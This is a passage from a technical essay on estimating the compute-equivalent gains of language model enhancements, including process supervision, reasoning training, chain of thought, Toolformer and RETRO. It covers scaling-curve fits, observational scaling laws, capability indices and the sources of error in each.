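The figures of 5 agree with the pair comparison, which put the gain on both benchmarks below 9. Davidson and colleagues find some of the other figures implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line fit is the cause, likely because MATH and OCWCourses were very hard for PaLM. An S-shaped curve is almost flat near the lowest scores, so a line fitted there underestimates how fast plain models would improve at higher scores and overestimates the gain. The smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM on both benchmarks, so these estimates also extrapolate beyond every plain model, a separate problem with its own remedies. A straight line is most reliable in the middle of a benchmark's range, with plain models on both sides of the enhanced score.

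### A worked example: process supervision

The estimate for process supervision is simple enough to follow each error through to the result. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier on human judgements of single reasoning steps, and it raised the score by about 8 points over the baseline, a verifier trained only on final answers. To convert this to compute, Davidson and colleagues used a larger model, pretrained with roughly 200 times as much compute, which scored 72 per cent with the baseline verifier while the smaller one scored 52. If 20 points cost a factor of 200, then 8 points cost

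200^(8/20) ≈ 8

In the earlier notation, the slope is 20/log₁₀ 200, or about 8.7 points per tenfold increase. This is another line through two points, so the data cannot show whether it is straight. All three inputs are also uncertain, and they do not matter equally:

| Input | Lower value | CEG | Value used | CEG | Higher value | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained from 200 times more compute | 15 | 17 | 20 | 8 | 25 | 5 |
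| Points gained from process supervision | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Ratio of training compute | 100 | 6 | 200 | 8 | 400 | 11 |

A five-point error in the rise between the two models changes the CEG from 8 to either 17 or 5. Errors this large are common. On a 500-question test, each score has a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3, or somewhat less if both models answer the same questions. A factor-of-two error in the compute ratio changes the CEG less, which helps because outsiders often have to guess the compute of commercial models.

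The slope matters so much because the logarithm of the gain is the performance improvement divided by the slope. If the true slope is r times the estimated one, the true CEG is the estimated CEG raised to the power 1/r. Large gains are therefore the least certain, even in relative terms. If the true slope is three quarters of the estimate, a reported CEG of 2 should have been 2.5, one of 8 should have been 16, and one of 100 should have been 464.

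### Putting an interval on the result

For a straight line, the standard error of log₁₀ CEG is approximately

√(s_g² + (log₁₀ CEG)² × s_b²) / b

where s_g is the standard error of the score gap and s_b that of the slope. Suppose the 8-point gap in the process-supervision example has a standard error of 2 points, and the 20-point rise one of 3, which makes s_b about 1.3. The standard error of log₁₀ CEG is then 0.27, and the 95 per cent interval for the CEG runs from about 2.5 to 28. The formula treats the two errors as independent. They share the smaller plain model's score, so the true interval would be slightly narrower.

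For a sigmoid, or when the compute figures are uncertain too, resampling is easier than algebra:

1. Draw a new set of questions at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and rescore every model on that same set.
2. Draw each model's training compute from the range of plausible values.
3. Refit the curve and calculate the CEG.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and report the middle 95 per cent of the results.

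Some of the refitted curves may be flat or falling. The data then give no upper limit on the gain, so the report can give only a lower bound. Discarding these curves would make the interval too narrow.

Resampling questions does not show how much the scores would vary between training runs, or whether the curve has the right form. Refitting the curve with one plain model left out at a time shows whether the estimated gain depends heavily on a single model. Fitting a second reasonable curve, such as a sigmoid alongside a straight line, shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of form. If the two curves give gains of 6 and 40, the report should include both.

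### Epoch AI's estimate for early reasoning models

In August 2025, Epoch AI applied the method to the first models with reasoning training. OpenAI's o1 did far better at mathematics and science than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied most likely took less than 20 per cent more training compute than their counterparts without reasoning training, so the extra training compute cannot account for much of the improvement.

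Epoch AI fitted sigmoid curves of score against training compute for OpenAI's GPT models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions), MATH level 5 (problems from high-school mathematics competitions) and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of a harder competition). To calculate each reasoning model's CEG, Epoch AI found the training compute at which the curve reached that model's score and divided it by GPT-4o's training compute. On GPQA Diamond, o1-high, which is o1 set to reason at greatest length, had a CEG of about 9. Epoch AI did the same calculation for o1-preview, o1-medium and o3-high, though o1-high had no score on the mock AIME.

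Few other developers had published enough for such an estimate. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models with usable data for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and nobody had compute estimates for Gemini. For Anthropic's Claude, the remaining candidate, Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added, because Anthropic described 3.7 without its "extended thinking" mode as an upgraded version of 3.5. The Claude gains were broadly similar to OpenAI's, between 1 and 100 with a central estimate of around 10.

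Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could also roughly separate the effect of longer thinking from that of reasoning training. It divided the CEG with extended thinking by the CEG without it. The two effects were about equal on a logarithmic scale, so a total gain of 10 would be roughly a factor of 3 from each. Claude 3.5's training compute cancels out in this division, so an error in that figure does not affect the estimate for longer thinking, but an error in the curve's slope does.

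This separation is imperfect because, even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so the share of the gain credited to training includes some longer thinking. Extended thinking increased Claude 3.7's output by a further factor of 10 to 20. Larger thinking budgets tended to give larger gains, so a reasoning model's CEG is incomplete without its thinking budget.

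Epoch AI lists several more weaknesses, including that its curves ignore improvements in pretraining methods between model generations. Newer GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so the curve is steeper than compute alone would make it, and the estimated gain may be too low. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute came with a threefold gain in efficiency, each step was worth a factor of 30, and a CEG read as 10 should be 30. Differences in post-training add to the problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 paper on forecasting benchmark scores, notes that post-training can shift scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute.

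There were also few data points, some benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, and pairing reasoning models with plain ones was partly guesswork. Very large gains describe hypothetical training runs, because there is not enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude bigger than the largest of the time. Synthetic text could fill the gap, but it would probably change how performance scales.

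The results also varied by benchmark. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7's gain on the mock AIME was four times its gain on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude gained more on MATH. In a wider comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models, about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI calls its figures highly uncertain but fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks. That seems fair, given that the gains ranged from none to a hundredfold. The estimate covers reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025, so it doesn't measure what later reasoning training has added.

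### Going from compute to loss, and from loss to score

The curves so far predict benchmark score directly from compute. Many researchers instead predict the loss from the scale of training, then predict the benchmark score from that loss. This is attractive because loss can fall steadily while the score is still stuck at the level of guessing. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this two-step approach as the traditional one and proposes an alternative from the theory of exam design.

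Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested this on OLMo 2, a family of openly documented models. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each size had four amounts of training text, from the compute-optimal amount to ten times as much. For each benchmark they measured the task loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the text of the correct answer. Their first step fits task loss to the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

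Loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Their second step fits a sigmoid that maps task loss to accuracy. This step can use models saved partway through training as well as finished ones, which gave about 1,400 data points instead of 16.

The targets were a 7B model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13B model trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1 per cent as much compute as the two targets together. Bhagia and colleagues predicted both targets' accuracy to within about 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The average error over eight benchmarks was about 4 points, and the error on ARC-Challenge, a science test, was 10 to 11. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where a small model's task loss fluctuated more near the end of training. Anyone fitting a baseline curve can measure this fluctuation in advance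 with little compute.

Calculating a CEG from a two-step fit means working backwards from the enhanced score to the loss at which a plain model would reach it, and then to the compute that gives this loss. The calculation doesn't use the enhanced model's own loss, because a prompt or a tool can raise accuracy without improving the underlying predictions.

The MMLU equations that Bhagia and colleagues publish show what this involves. For the 7B model they give a task loss of about 0.75 and an accuracy of about 51 per cent. Suppose an enhancement adds 5 points. A plain model would need a loss of about 0.69 for that, and the first equation reaches 0.69 if parameters and tokens both grow by a factor of 2.55. Compute then grows by 2.55², so the CEG is about 6.5. On the same curve, a 2-point error in accuracy corresponds to a factor of about 2 in compute. An impressive forecast of a model's score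 can still be a rough guide to a CEG. (The example scales up a model trained on far more text than is optimal. A strict CEG would follow the compute-optimal mix of parameters and tokens.)

Bhagia and colleagues also tried compute alone as the input, but it fitted the ladder's losses less well on every benchmark than separate terms for parameters and tokens. A well-proportioned model and a small one trained for very long can use the same compute but differ in loss. A baseline curve therefore needs either models with about the same ratio of tokens to parameters or both numbers as inputs.

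The format of the test also limits the method. Bhagia and colleagues took a model's answer to be the answer text it gave the highest probability. When the questions instead listed the options and asked for a letter, small models scored no better than chance, and larger models' accuracy jumped suddenly during training. They couldn't use the ladder for the second step, so they had to use partly trained versions of the target models.

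### Do benchmark scores follow a smooth curve?

Any fitted CEG assumes that plain scores rise regularly with compute. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this holds by plotting scores against pretraining loss for 46 benchmark tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were very noisy or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

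The same task could also give different results in different experiments. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean trend in those of another group, which had used more answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second group's results, because that group's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed to give better scores at equal loss.

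The figure of 39 per cent is too pessimistic for some uses of a CEG. Lourie and colleagues wanted to predict the performance of large models from small ones, so they counted a sudden rise as irregular. A sudden rise matters little if unenhanced models score both above and below the enhanced model, because the curve then only has to interpolate between them. A benchmark on which scores fall or show no trend as models grow is useless for either purpose. They also drew on only two research projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may overcome the difficulties.

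Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, make the strongest case that benchmark scores rise regularly with compute. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With the number of tokens per parameter fixed at 20, their two-parameter curve predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The average error was about 1.5 points, compared with more than 4 for two-step methods, which predict the loss first and then the score from the loss. The two-step methods often fit the smaller models more closely but predicted the larger ones less accurately. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted loss, which the second step magnifies.

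This seems to contradict Bhagia and colleagues, whose one-step predictions were off by more than 30 points on average. But they fitted seven parameters to 16 finished models with varying amounts of training text, while Krajewski and colleagues fitted two parameters to dozens of models with a fixed ratio of training text to model size. A direct curve seems the better choice when there are many comparable models. The two-step method makes better use of the data when there are only a few finished models but many saved checkpoints.

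The regularity also has limits. Krajewski and colleagues left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, because low scores disturbed the fit. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web text, stayed at chance on mathematics and code, so a curve applies only to the mixture of training data it was fitted on. The fits cover only pretrained models, and the paper gives average errors but no calibrated intervals.

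*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested, outside those conditions, sigmoids that predict accuracy from loss. Across 66 tasks, the sigmoids had an average error of 3.6 points, even though they were given the future model's true loss. The error was around four times as high on new model families as on a repeat run of a model used in the fit. A CEG for one family should therefore not use another family's curve without a correction, and fits that span many families need a different method.

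Hu and colleagues instead train a small neural network to predict how scores develop, using accuracy records on the 66 tasks from 144 past training runs. It cut the average error to 2.0 points. It also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of outcomes contained 77.6 per cent. One could extract a CEG by increasing the compute in the forecast until the predicted score reached the enhanced score. But that CEG would be measured against longer training of the same model, which is usually a less efficient use of compute than training a larger one.

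Curve fits fail worst when scores are near zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an ordinary sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted nearly 100 per cent for the 32B model, which scored 12 per cent. On GSM8K, a sigmoid fitted to small models from Delphi, a family built for scaling research, underpredicted the largest model's score by 13 points. At the slope from the process-supervision example, 8.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 13-point error is equivalent to a factor of about 31 in compute.

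They address this by making the benchmark easier by degrees. They show the models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each word, and fit one curve relating scores to both compute and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero gives a forecast for the original benchmark. This cut the error on Delphi to under 3 points, and the median error across all the families and benchmarks they report from 21 points to 4.3. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several training runs at most sizes, each from a different random start, and 10.2 points with a single run at most sizes. However, the method needs worked solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues found few open model families suitable for testing it. Of the five they used, only Delphi was designed as a ladder with one data recipe.

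A hint is a kind of enhancement, so the same experiments come close to measuring a CEG directly. On the charts of compute against help, lines of equal accuracy were roughly parallel, so a given amount of help had about the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, whatever the accuracy. The effects of other enhancements are less regular. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on puzzles, across ten sizes and eleven pretraining budgets. Fine-tuning on the answers alone raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt at every scale, but the gain in the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts shrank as models grew. With a grid like this, one can fit a second curve to the enhanced models and report the CEG at each scale.

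Before relying on a baseline curve, it is worth testing it on an unenhanced model left out of the fit. One way is to fit the curve to every unenhanced model except the largest, then calculate the largest model's CEG as if it had an enhancement. The CEG should be 1. If it is 3 or 1/3, the curve's error is large enough that an enhancement with an estimated gain of 3 may have done nothing.

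## Estimating gains from many model families at once

Fitting a curve to a single family takes at least three plain models, or five if the curve's floor and ceiling are unknown, and developers seldom release that many. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covers 77 open models from 21 families, an average of fewer than four per family. Larger families can still give unreliable forecasts. In the same paper, Qwen1.5, with seven sizes, and OPT, with eight, each gave an accurate forecast for stronger models on one task and a poor one on another.

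Pooling the families gives more data, but the same amount of training compute produces very different results in different families. OPT-66B took about 7.1 × 10²² FLOP to train and Phi-2 about 2.3 × 10²². On MMLU, where guessing scores 25 per cent, OPT-66B scored 27 and Phi-2 scored 58. No single curve of score against compute can fit both. An observational scaling law avoids this problem by predicting a model's score on a target task from its scores on other benchmarks, and relating those scores to training compute only at the end. All the data come from public models, so no new models need to be trained.

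### From benchmark scores to equivalent compute

Ruan and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each standard benchmark. Theirs had eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval.
2. Reduce the columns to a few capability measures by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the columns that preserve most of the variation between models. Three sums preserved about 97 per cent of it, and the first, roughly an overall average, nearly 80 per cent. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.
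3. Check that these measures rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute within each family. For the first measure, the line explained over 90 per cent of the variation. The height and steepness of the line can differ between families.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve from the capability measures S₁, S₂ and S₃ to the score p on the target task.
5. Choose a reference family and use its models to convert capability into compute.

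The curve in the fourth step is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−P)), with P = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

For the fifth step, Ruan and colleagues chose Llama 2 as the reference family and fitted a line P = v + w × log₁₀ C to its models. Turning the line around gives any model's equivalent compute, C̄:

log₁₀ C̄ = (P − v) / w

A model's equivalent compute is the training compute a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well on the target task. With the published weights for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, Phi-2 has an equivalent compute of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 27 times its training compute. Microsoft trained Phi-2 partly on synthetic text, and the usual estimate of training compute leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

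Equivalent compute depends on the target task, because the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ change from task to task, and on the reference family. Dozens of models determine the curve from capability to score, but only the three sizes of Llama 2 determine w, the slope that converts capability into compute. The shortage of model sizes therefore still affects this conversion, and any error in w carries over to the CEG.

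### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

For each of three prompting methods, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the GSM8K scores of the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. The plain prompt contained solved examples without reasoning, and the chain-of-thought prompt contained eight examples with reasoning. The third method, self-consistency, sampled five chains of thought and took the most common answer. The capability measures excluded GSM8K so that its scores would not be used to predict themselves.

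For all three methods, the capability measures gave a lower mean squared error on the held-out models than training compute or model size did. The advantage was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, where training compute also predicted scores reasonably well, with and without chain of thought, except for the Phi models. Ruan and colleagues also published their equations in May 2024, before testing them on 20 newer models from eight families. The equations again predicted scores more accurately than training compute did, but they were somewhat off for plain prompting. That error matters for a CEG, which relies on the plain-prompting curve.

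The tests on agents used fewer models. AgentBench and AgentBoard score models on tasks that take many steps, such as operating software. Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of the models on each benchmark, including GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and accurately predicted their scores from models that did much worse. But each benchmark covered only a few dozen models, so they tested these predictions on only a handful. When they held out a fifth of the AgentBench models instead, the curve underestimated the stronger ones.

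These tests did not compare agents with and without a scaffold, so they do not measure the CEG of scaffolding, but they provide a baseline for estimating it. On the AgentBench curve, P rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in Llama-2-Chat compute, so a better scaffold that raised a model's score from 20 to 30 per cent would have a CEG of about 3.5.

Such a study can be repeated with fewer than 47 models. A set of 12, chosen by a statistical criterion to represent the range of capabilities, gave nearly the same curves as all 47. Randomly chosen sets did much worse, even with 20 models.

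### Reading a gain from the fitted curves

Ruan and colleagues do not calculate CEGs, but their equations for GSM8K contain everything needed. With C̄ in units of 10²¹ FLOP, they are:

Plain prompt: P = 1.09 × log₁₀ C̄ − 4.77

Chain of thought: P = 2.04 × log₁₀ C̄ − 5.53

Llama 2 7B has a C̄ of 84. The second equation gives P = −1.60, a score of about 17 per cent. The first equation reaches the same P when log₁₀ C̄ is 2.90, or about 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing by 8.4 × 10²² gives a CEG of about 9.5. The same calculation for all three sizes of Llama 2 gives:

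| Model | Predicted plain score | Predicted score with chain of thought | Plain compute needed to match (FLOP) | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 17% | 8.0 × 10²³ | 9.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8% | 26% | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 17% | 61% | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 71 |

The gain grows with model size because the chain-of-thought curve is almost twice as steep as the plain one. The curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and below that, chain of thought lowers the predicted score. A single CEG for chain of thought on GSM8K would not show how the effect changes with scale. The figure for the 7B model is close to the lower bound of 9 that Davidson and colleagues found for PaLM, but the figure for the 70B model depends on extending the plain curve to 71 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model.

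An error in the plain slope again affects the largest gain most. If the slope were 20% steeper and the gap in P stayed the same, the CEG of 9.5 would fall to 6.6 and the CEG of 71 would fall to 35.

The choice of baseline also matters. Taking the most common of five answers has a CEG of only about 1.1 for the 7B model and 1.3 for the 70B model when the baseline is the chain-of-thought curve.

For a model outside the reference family, the denominator of CEG should be the model's equivalent compute on the plain curve. Using Phi-2's actual training compute instead would make its CEG 27 times as large and attribute the benefit of its unusual training data to chain of thought.

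### Separating a family's efficiency from the effect of size

Giving every family its own slope, as Ruan and colleagues do, requires several models per family. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, let families differ only in efficiency. They model benchmark scores as mixtures of a few underlying skills, and each skill as

skill = family efficiency + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N × log D)

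with N for parameters and D for training tokens, as before. The three β values are the same for every family, so a single model is enough to place a new family on the scale. Keeping N and D separate also allows for skills that depend more on one than the other. In their fit, reasoning depended mostly on model size, while knowledge depended on both.

The data covered 30 families and 12 benchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues held out one family at a time, gave their method only the smallest model from that family, and predicted the scores of the larger ones. Their predictions were often more accurate than those from curves based on total compute or from an adapted version of Ruan and colleagues' method. The approach still needs at least one model from the family, and its most flexible version isn't guaranteed to work on models very different from those used to fit it.

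Maia Polo and colleagues treated the instruction-tuned version of a model, which is trained further to follow users' requests, as a separate family. The difference in efficiency between the two versions measures the effect of the tuning. This effect was large and positive for instruction following in every family they show, and mixed for knowledge and reasoning. To convert such a difference into a CEG, one would calculate how much N and D must grow to raise the untuned model's skill by the same amount. The CEG for instruction following would be very large, because tuning changed this skill far more than size and data did. This is consistent with the survey's figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT.

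With shared slopes, an enhancement can only raise or lower a family's whole line, so its estimated effect on a skill is the same at every model size. In the GSM8K example, chain of thought changes the slope itself, so a shared-slope fit would average its small effect on weak models with its large effect on strong ones.

### Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

A table of scores has many gaps when it covers models from several years, since developers stop running old benchmarks once models do well on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by borrowing from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. (C and D are not compute and data here.) The predicted score is

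score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Two models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they were tested on. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained 81 per cent of the variation on average.

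Compute plays no part in this fit. Ho and colleagues add it afterwards with a line, C_m = k × ln(compute) + constant, fitted within families that share a training recipe. They used the line to study progress in training methods, but it also gives a CEG. If an enhancement raises capability by Δ, then

CEG = e^(Δ/k)

On their scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1-high has 2.28. If the two had the same pretraining compute, the difference of 0.51 gives these results:

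| Models used to estimate k | k | CEG of o1-high over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 13 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 70 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 21 |
| All models with compute estimates, pooled | 0.22 | 10 |

The choice of reference family alone changes the estimated CEG by a factor of more than five. Ho and colleagues don't know why k is so low for Llama 3.1 and are more suspicious of that estimate, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. The pooled slope includes the effect of better training methods, as does the slope of Epoch AI's GPT curve, so the CEG of 10 is probably too low. The GPT curve gave a similar CEG, about 9, for o1-high on GPQA Diamond.

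The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a continuously updated version of this scale. It combined 41 benchmarks at the time of Epoch AI's *Overview*. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that guessing scores zero and, where the rate of faulty questions is known, the best achievable score is one. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, for example, reports errors in 43 per cent of the problems in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to enter the index. Epoch AI now estimates capability, difficulty and slope with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each. It sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Every update refits all the models together, so an old model's score can shift slightly without new data about it. A CEG based on the index should therefore come with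 the date of the scores.

When a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking, its published ECI score uses the highest result on each benchmark. This merges results with and without an enhancement, which a CEG needs to keep separate. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a procedure that could solve this problem. It calculates a separate index for mathematics or software by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and refitting only the models' capabilities. Someone measuring an enhancement could do the same with two sets of scores for one model, one with the enhancement and one without.

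The small plain models that determine the slope also have the least certain scores. In Epoch AI's list from the end of 2025, the interval for GPT-5.1 ran from 149 to 152, while the one for Llama 2 7B ran from 68 to 103 and overlapped with Llama 2 70B's, which began at 96. The errors in the two Llama scores are probably related, so the slope between them may be better known than these intervals suggest. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI staff said they prioritize testing frontier models and cover smaller ones less consistently.

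A single score also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on recognising places in images, with Gemini models showing roughly the reverse. The CEG of an enhancement aimed at one skill therefore depends on the index's mix of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their mix probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, which would favour a reasoning model such as o1. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with four after adding human test-takers. No single ranking can fit both people and models, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

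### Errors that inflate or deflate the gain

As with a single-family curve, too steep a slope for the plain models lowers the CEG, and too flat a slope raises it.

| Problem | Immediate effect | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| The curve ignores improvements in training methods between generations | Slope too steep | Too low |
| Small plain models learned from the outputs of larger ones | Slope too flat | Too high |
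| The compute figures behind the slope contain random errors | Slope too flat | Too high |
| The plain version already has part of the enhancement | Gain too small | Too low |
| Benchmark questions leaked mainly into larger plain models' training data | Slope too steep | Too low |
| Benchmark questions leaked into data used only for the enhancement | Gain too large | Too high |
| The denominator is the actual compute of an unusually efficient base model | Denominator too small | Too high |

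Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, flattens the slope because small models then do better than their own training compute would allow. Ho and colleagues removed known distilled models for this reason, but developers often don't disclose distillation, and even a frontier model such as o3 may be partly distilled. In their data, restoring the distilled models, which added the Qwen 2.5 family, lowered the average slope k only slightly, from 0.168 to 0.1625. That would raise the CEG of o1-high from 21 to 23, a small change compared with the differences between families.

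Hidden post-training is harder to remove from the baseline. Ruan and colleagues kept out openly declared tuning by using only pretrained base models for their GSM8K curves and analysing instruction-tuned models separately. But a developer can include worked solutions or instructions in the pretraining data, which gives the base model some of the benefit before anyone applies the enhancement. If developers do this more for their larger or newer models, the slope also becomes too steep, which lowers the CEG further.

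Leaked benchmark questions can bias the result in either direction, and Ruan and colleagues' method does not correct for them. Deliberate tuning to benchmarks has similar effects. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this tuning than developers of closed models. A plain curve built from such open-weight models overstates their real ability. Plain models would then seem to need less compute to match a closed enhanced model, and that model's CEG would be too low. Using a curve and an enhanced model from the same developer avoids this mismatch.

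Most compute figures for open models come from the rule 6 × N × D, and they are reliable when the developer has published both N and D. Random errors in outsiders' estimates for closed models scatter the points horizontally and flatten the fitted line. Fitting the line to a reference family with published figures keeps these errors out of the slope, but an error in the enhanced model's compute still affects any CEG that uses that compute as the denominator. Llama 2 is a good reference family, although it has only three sizes.

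Differences in testing add further noise. Epoch AI found that different sources report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and it suspects the cause is differences in prompts and other settings that testers often don't report. If the enhanced scores come from a paper and the plain ones from a leaderboard, part of the apparent gain may be due to the test set-up. Testing the models with and without the enhancement using the same code removes this error, and is practical with the sets of about a dozen models that Ruan and colleagues recommend.

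## Choosing the benchmark and the base model size

Using a different benchmark or base model (the model that receives the enhancement) can change a CEG by a factor of ten or more, even if every score and compute estimate is accurate.

### One enhancement on several benchmarks

Davidson and colleagues' estimates for Toolformer, which uses tools, and RETRO, which looks up stored passages, show how widely such estimates can vary.

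| Enhancement | Benchmark | Largest plain model beaten | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, arithmetic and dates | GPT-3 175B (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) | above 20 |
| Toolformer | Question answering | OPT-66B (1.1 × 10²³ FLOP) | above 7 |
| Toolformer | Translation | none | about 1 |
| RETRO | Wikitext103 (Wikipedia articles) | 7.5B baseline | above 43 |
| RETRO | C4 (web text) | 7.5B baseline | above 17 |
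| RETRO | Curation Corpus (news summaries) and LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word) | none | close to 1 |

Toolformer's gain depends on how much each tool adds. A calculator, for example, does the arithmetic that a small model gets wrong. RETRO's gain depends on its store of text, which probably helps most when it contains passages similar to the test text. On Wikitext103, the smallest RETRO model beat the largest model without retrieval, so 43 is the highest bound that could be calculated from these models.

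The two comparisons on C4 cannot show whether RETRO's gain grows with model size, because they give only lower bounds from widely spaced models. The 172M model with retrieval beat a plain 1.5B model, a ratio of 8, and the 425M model with retrieval beat a plain 7.5B model, a ratio of 17. A gain of 25 at both sizes would produce the same results, because the 172M model would perform like a plain 4.3B model and the 425M model like a plain 10.6B model.

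Recent models show a similar dependence on subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates a high score that models can attain after post-training for each amount of pretraining compute. Pretrained models already come close to that score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge than MMLU. They fall well short of it on the hardest MATH problems and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Post-training will therefore look weaker on a set of benchmarks made up mostly of knowledge tests than on one made up mostly of mathematics. Epoch AI's estimates for reasoning models varied across benchmarks in the same way.

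### Chain of thought, estimated twice

Davidson and colleagues used two sets of experiments to estimate the gain from chain of thought and got very different answers. The main estimate uses PaLM results that Wei and colleagues published in 2022. The prompt contained a few solved examples with the reasoning written out.

On GSM8K and MAWPS, two sets of mathematics word problems, chain of thought improved PaLM 62B more than moving to PaLM 540B would have, which gives a CEG of about 9. The CEG was also 9 on a set of sports questions. The gain was largest on a task that involves joining letters from several words, where chain of thought improved performance more than moving from 8B to 540B, so the CEG was above 67. On a version of the task that differed from the examples in the prompt, the CEG was above 9. Gains on the other mathematics and commonsense benchmarks were smaller.

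The re-estimate uses data from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. They tested chat assistants of several sizes on eight multiple-choice datasets, with a prompt that had no solved examples and started the model off with "Let's think step by step". The table compares the estimated gains at 52B parameters with the scores that Lanham and colleagues report for a 175B model. The estimates come from a line through the plain scores of only two models, the larger of which is the 175B model.

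| Dataset | CEG at 52B | 175B score, plain | 175B score, chain of thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 2 | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.7 | 82 | 84 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1.5 | 88 | 90 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 1.4 | 96 | 96 | +0.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.4 | 59 | 63 | +4.4 |
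| LogiQA (logic) | 1.3 | 42 | 43 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 1.2 | 68 | 71 | +3.8 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.05 | 28 | 43 | +15.3 |

AQuA has by far the largest improvement in score, but its CEG of 0.05 is meaningless because the fitted line slopes downwards. This value implies that chain of thought raised the 52B model's score by about 2.5 times as much as the score without chain of thought fell between the two model sizes. If the score without chain of thought had risen by as much as it fell, the same improvement would have given a CEG of 20.

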